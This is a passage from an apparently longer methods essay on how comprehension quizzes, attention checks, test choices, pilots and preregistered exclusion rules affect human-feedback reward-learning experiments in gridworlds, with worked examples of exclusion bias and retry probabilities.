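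The group given regret lessons lost 1 of 11 people, compared with 9 of 19 in the control group. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.05 for this difference. This is suggestive, but it is easy to find one striking comparison among several after seeing the results. The question experiment adds support because its participants received the same basic training as the controls in the lesson experiment. Together, these four groups lost 42 of 79 people. Comparing them with the regret group gives a p-value of about 0.008, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments.

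If the regret lessons did reduce exclusions, their content probably matters more than their length, because the partial-return lessons were also long and did not reduce exclusions. To work out the best possible final score, a participant has to plan a route and discover that driving through a roadblock or over brick is sometimes worthwhile. Two of the six quiz questions test whether participants know this. Lessons in planning may therefore be a good way to correct misunderstandings, but 11 people are too few to establish this.

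### How exclusions can hide or create an effect

The uneven exclusions also make the groups harder to compare. Suppose half of all recruits are quick learners, who follow the target score 80% of the time, and half are slow learners, who follow it 60% of the time. Suppose also that the lessons don't change how anyone judges paths but do help slow learners pass the quiz.

| | Quick learners | Slow learners | All recruits | People who pass the quiz |
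|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 80% | 60% | 70% | 80% (quick learners only) |
| Trained group | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% (everyone) |

Comparing all participants correctly shows that the lessons have no effect on agreement. After exclusions, the lessons appear to reduce agreement by 10 percentage points. Recruiting replacements doesn't fix this, because they have to pass the same quiz.

A bias like this would make the regret lessons look less effective than they were, so the real gain could be larger than the observed 6.6 points. But the bias could also make the lessons look more effective than they were, if the people who passed only because of them were unusually good at judging paths by regret.

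Dropping participants because of something measured after treatment began, such as a failed attention check, can bias results by any amount and in either direction. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) show this in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. They also reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that about a quarter had dropped participants this way.

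Excluding the same share of each group can still bias the results. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) point out in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that different kinds of people may fail in each group. In the lesson experiment, the control and partial-return groups each lost 9 of 19 people, but the controls may have failed because they had too little practice and the partial-return group because the lessons tired them.

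Aronow and colleagues give a method for calculating how large the bias could be among people who would pass in either group. In the example above, up to half of the trained people who passed might have failed as controls. The researcher can't tell which ones, so the average for the rest lies between the average of the lowest-scoring half (60%) and that of the highest-scoring half (80%). The control average is 80%, so the effect of the lessons is between −20 and 0 points, a range that includes the true effect of zero.

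The method gives much wider ranges for the real experiments. If the observed exclusion rates are exact, up to 52% of the people who passed in the regret-lesson group might have failed as controls. For the partial-return lessons, up to 90% of those who passed in either group might have failed in the other, so the range would depend on the highest and lowest scorer among ten people. In the question experiment, more than half of the controls and at least half of every other group failed. The data therefore place no limits on the effect, because there may be nobody who would have passed both as a control and in another group.

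People who fail a check may also have understood the task differently rather than ignored it. Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on nuclear weapons with 2,733 people. Participants read a news story about how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work, then picked a description of the difference. The original researchers had dropped anyone who picked the wrong description. In the repeated version, some of those who failed saw a drop in effectiveness as large when the researchers called it moderate. Keeping them in the analysis noticeably changed the results, giving stronger support to the original study's main claim.

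Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing everyone they assigned to each group, or by excluding people only for failing a check given before assignment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could have taught the grid's rules to all recruits, given them the quiz, and then randomly assigned those who passed to lessons or no lessons. The result would apply only to people who pass such a quiz.

### Before or after the feedback

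A comprehension check before participants give feedback can correct a false belief before it affects the data. But participants may forget the rules afterwards, as many of König-Kersting's did within minutes. A quiz at the end can detect this, but too late to improve their feedback. Participants may also have learned a rule late in the session, so a correct answer at the end does not show what they believed earlier.

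A researcher can use both an early and a late quiz, excluding people only for failing the early one and using the late one to describe what participants remembered. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) describes a study that also asked questions halfway through, before participants started a task with new payment rules. Questions at that point are particularly useful when an experiment introduces a second grid.

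Early checks also spare participants from doing most of the work before being turned away. For this reason, Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?*, which sets out the recruitment site's rules, requires comprehension checks to come at the start. Participants must be able to reread the instructions and have at least two attempts, and researchers can't reject the work of those who fail.

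The evidence that a quiz alone improves understanding is weak. In *Instructions*, Freeman, Kimbrough and colleagues (2018) had 308 people play a simple computer game and decide when to make a single switch to another task. Switching in the 22nd minute earned seven dollars, but switching earlier earned only 20 cents and was worse than never switching. The instructions explained this, and everyone had practice rounds.

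| Instructions | Average quiz score out of 6 | Switched too early |
|---|---|---|
| On screen, no quiz | | 44% |
| On screen, with a quiz | 4.1 | 47% |
| Quiz, then the answers read aloud | 4.1 | 33% |
| The same, with pay for correct answers | 4.3 | 24% |
| The same without pay, but with the instructions repeated | 4.5 | 18% |
| The same without pay, but with a paper copy to keep | 5.4 | 23% |
| Fuller instructions and a quiz, no answers given | 4.6 | 22% |

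The quiz made no difference when participants didn't learn the answers. Several additions roughly halved the error rate, but none brought it close to zero. A paper copy was among the cheapest of these and took no extra time. The equivalent in an online gridworld is leaving the price table on the screen.

In *An experiment on experimental instructions*, Bigoni and Dragone (2011) found that longer instructions did not significantly improve understanding of an economic game, but short on-screen instructions that required participants to enter something did.

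### What to ask about

A quiz can cover symbols, rules of movement, the goal or the format of the study. Each kind of question leaves some misunderstandings undetected.

| Subject | Example for the delivery grid | Who could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | What happens when the van hits a sheep? | Someone who knows, but misses the sheep in the animation |
| Rules of movement | Where is the van after it drives into a house? | Someone with a false belief about roadblocks |
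| Goal | Is a quick trip worth 42 points better than a slower one worth 44? | Someone who knows the goal but can't plan a route |
| Study format | Should you consider what happens after the three moves? | Someone who knows the format but not the prices |

The format question has a right answer only if the researchers have chosen one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used neutral wording that did not specify an answer, so they could have asked participants how they read the question but could not have marked any reading wrong. Shaheen and colleagues could mark answers to their format question because Elfie never carried out any plan.

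The form of a question also affects what it measures. Recall questions are quick, but a participant can remember that brick costs extra without being able to use the fact. Prediction questions require people to apply a rule to a particular map, but they test only the rules that map involves. Asking people to drive the van tests several rules together, but someone can reach the destination by trial and error. Someone who knows every rule may also take a poor route, so a pass mark based on points would partly measure planning skill.

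Attention checks typically tell the participant to select a certain answer, so they catch people who aren't reading, but a careful reader who mistakenly thinks that sheep are prizes will pass. They also miss many dishonest respondents. Pew Research Center found that 76% of the survey cases it identified as bogus passed both an attention check and a check for answering too fast. Time limits also reveal little about comprehension. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a study of how people teach a robot their preferences, excluded 5 of 106 people for taking over 100 minutes, but the other 101 could still have misunderstood the task.

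Quiz questions, like prediction questions, could influence participants. Roux and Thöni (2025), in *Do control questions influence behavior in experiments?*, tested for this in a game about competing firms and found no evidence of it. However, Prolific warns that attention checks can change participants' behavior.

### Retries

Letting participants retake a comprehension quiz gives them a chance to learn, but it also makes passing weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose a quiz has three questions with three options each, and participants must answer all three correctly. Someone who guesses has a 4% chance of passing. If the quiz then identifies the wrong answers and allows a second attempt, the chance rises to 30%. With unlimited attempts, everyone can pass by elimination.

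Some researchers allow unlimited attempts. Participants in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* received 15 to 20 minutes of instructions, had to retake a quiz until they scored 100%, and then completed three practice trials. Requiring a perfect score ensures that everyone has at least seen the correct answers.

A researcher who also wants to measure understanding can save each participant's first attempt and ask about the same rule in a new way on the retry. For example, if a participant has just learned by elimination that the van doesn't pass through a house, the researcher could ask them to predict what happens at a different house on another map.

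### Test choices

A pair of paths in which one is clearly worse can reveal a participant's false belief while they are giving feedback. In the lesson and question experiments, the last pair always had one path that hit a sheep and one that didn't, and participants who chose wrongly were excluded. In the experiment that displayed scores, which followed Knox and colleagues' procedure, every participant saw at least one such pair. This makes it more likely that everyone in the earlier study also saw a few such pairs. If so, accidental choices would explain only a small part of that study's 35 exclusions under the sheep rule.

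A single test pair is an imprecise check of understanding. The table shows the chance of exclusion for someone who understands the grid but makes a mistake 5% of the time, someone who guesses, and someone who thinks sheep are prizes and picks them 95% of the time.

| Rule | Understands, sometimes slips | Guesses | Thinks sheep are prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, exclude for one error | 5% | 50% | 95% |
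| Five pairs, exclude for one error | 23% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| Five pairs, exclude for two or more errors | 2% | 81% | Nearly 100% |

Allowing one mistake in five protects nearly all the people who understand, and still removes most of the others.

Test choices can penalize participants for a real preference, a risk that quiz questions about movement do not carry. In the delivery grid, the experimenters had told participants that they would lose 50 points for a sheep, so they had some reason to call the choice wrong. The labellers in *Residual Reward Models* who preferred a graceful path to a higher-scoring one had also seen the scores, and a strict rule would have removed them for that preference. If researchers exclude everyone who disagrees with the reward function, the remaining answers will agree with it. Outside the laboratory, where the purpose is to find out what people want, researchers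 may be unable to safely mark any choice as wrong, though they can still check whether participants know what happens when a robot meets a wall.

The safest test pairs have two paths that differ only in the feature being tested. Asking people who fail why they chose as they did would also help distinguish a misreading from a preference.

### What pilots can find

A pilot, a small trial run before the main study, is a good way to discover misunderstandings that the researchers have not thought of, especially if they ask participants to explain their choices in their own words. A pilot with ten people has an 89% chance of including at least one person with a false belief that 20% of recruits hold, but only a 40% chance if 5% hold it. Pilots are much worse at measuring how common a belief is. If two of the ten participants hold it, the true share among recruits could plausibly be anywhere from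 3% to 56%.

Freeman and colleagues used their earlier participants much like a pilot group. Their fuller instructions stressed the details those participants had missed and added four worked examples. With these instructions, 22% of people switched too early, compared with 47% under the original ones. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* (Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis, 2013) describes online category-learning experiments that did not at first reproduce laboratory results. Participants' comments afterwards showed that some had misread the instructions, so the researchers added an instruction check.

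Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a pilot to set participants' pay, but they chose the wording of their questions by proposing options and voting among themselves. If they had shown the candidate questions to a few participants before the main experiment, with the coin and roadblock from the earlier street example, they might have learned how people read "better decision-making".

Researchers can also use a pilot to choose an exclusion rule and keep it for the main study. In the first experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, 21 of 57 people answered randomly. The researchers set cut-offs that removed them, including a minimum accuracy of 60%, which a person could reach by pressing the same button every time. They used the same cut-offs in all later experiments.

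### Fixing the rule in advance

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their quiz cut-off from a histogram of the scores, which is not unusual. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) set several exclusion limits at points where a graph visibly bent. Nothing suggests that either team picked a cut-off to favour a result, but another reasonable choice might have changed the findings.

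Preregistration removes that doubt because researchers publish the exclusion rule, with a date, before they collect the data. *One at a Time?* (2026), a study of how emergency patients are assigned to doctors, used a preregistered rule to exclude anyone who made three or more errors on a five-question quiz, which removed 21 people. Northeastern University's *Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) advises researchers to specify in advance what counts as a low-quality response.

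Preregistering an exclusion rule doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. In the first study in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), the rule excluded people only if they both failed an attention check and got all three memory questions wrong, and none of the 481 participants did. The researchers reported this and used a stricter rule in the later studies, which removed between one and four people from each. Because they disclosed the change, readers can judge it.

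A very strict exclusion rule can remove many participants who did not make the mistake it is meant to catch. In Freeman and colleagues' experiment, only one of the 73 people with a perfect quiz score switched too early, by 28 seconds. Requiring a perfect score would therefore have removed almost all the errors. But it would also have excluded 192 of the 265 people who took the quiz, and about 58% of those 192 did not switch too early.

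Every cut-off involves this trade-off, so it helps to report results both with and without the excluded participants, as König-Kersting did. In a gridworld study, the full sample would show what a learning method does with the feedback that recruits actually give, and the restricted sample would show what it does with feedback from people who know the gridworld's rules. Researchers would have to keep everyone's data to run both analyses, and they should report exclusions by group and by exclusion rule. *Unpacking Interpretability* also reports how many people broke two exclusion rules at once.

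Published gridworld reward-learning studies that set their exclusion criteria before analysing the data are hard to find. The closest example is probably *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, a gridworld study that excluded participants and trials this way but is not about reward learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report counts by group, which is unusually informative for this field. Without those counts, readers could not have seen that ten of the eleven people given the regret lessons were kept.
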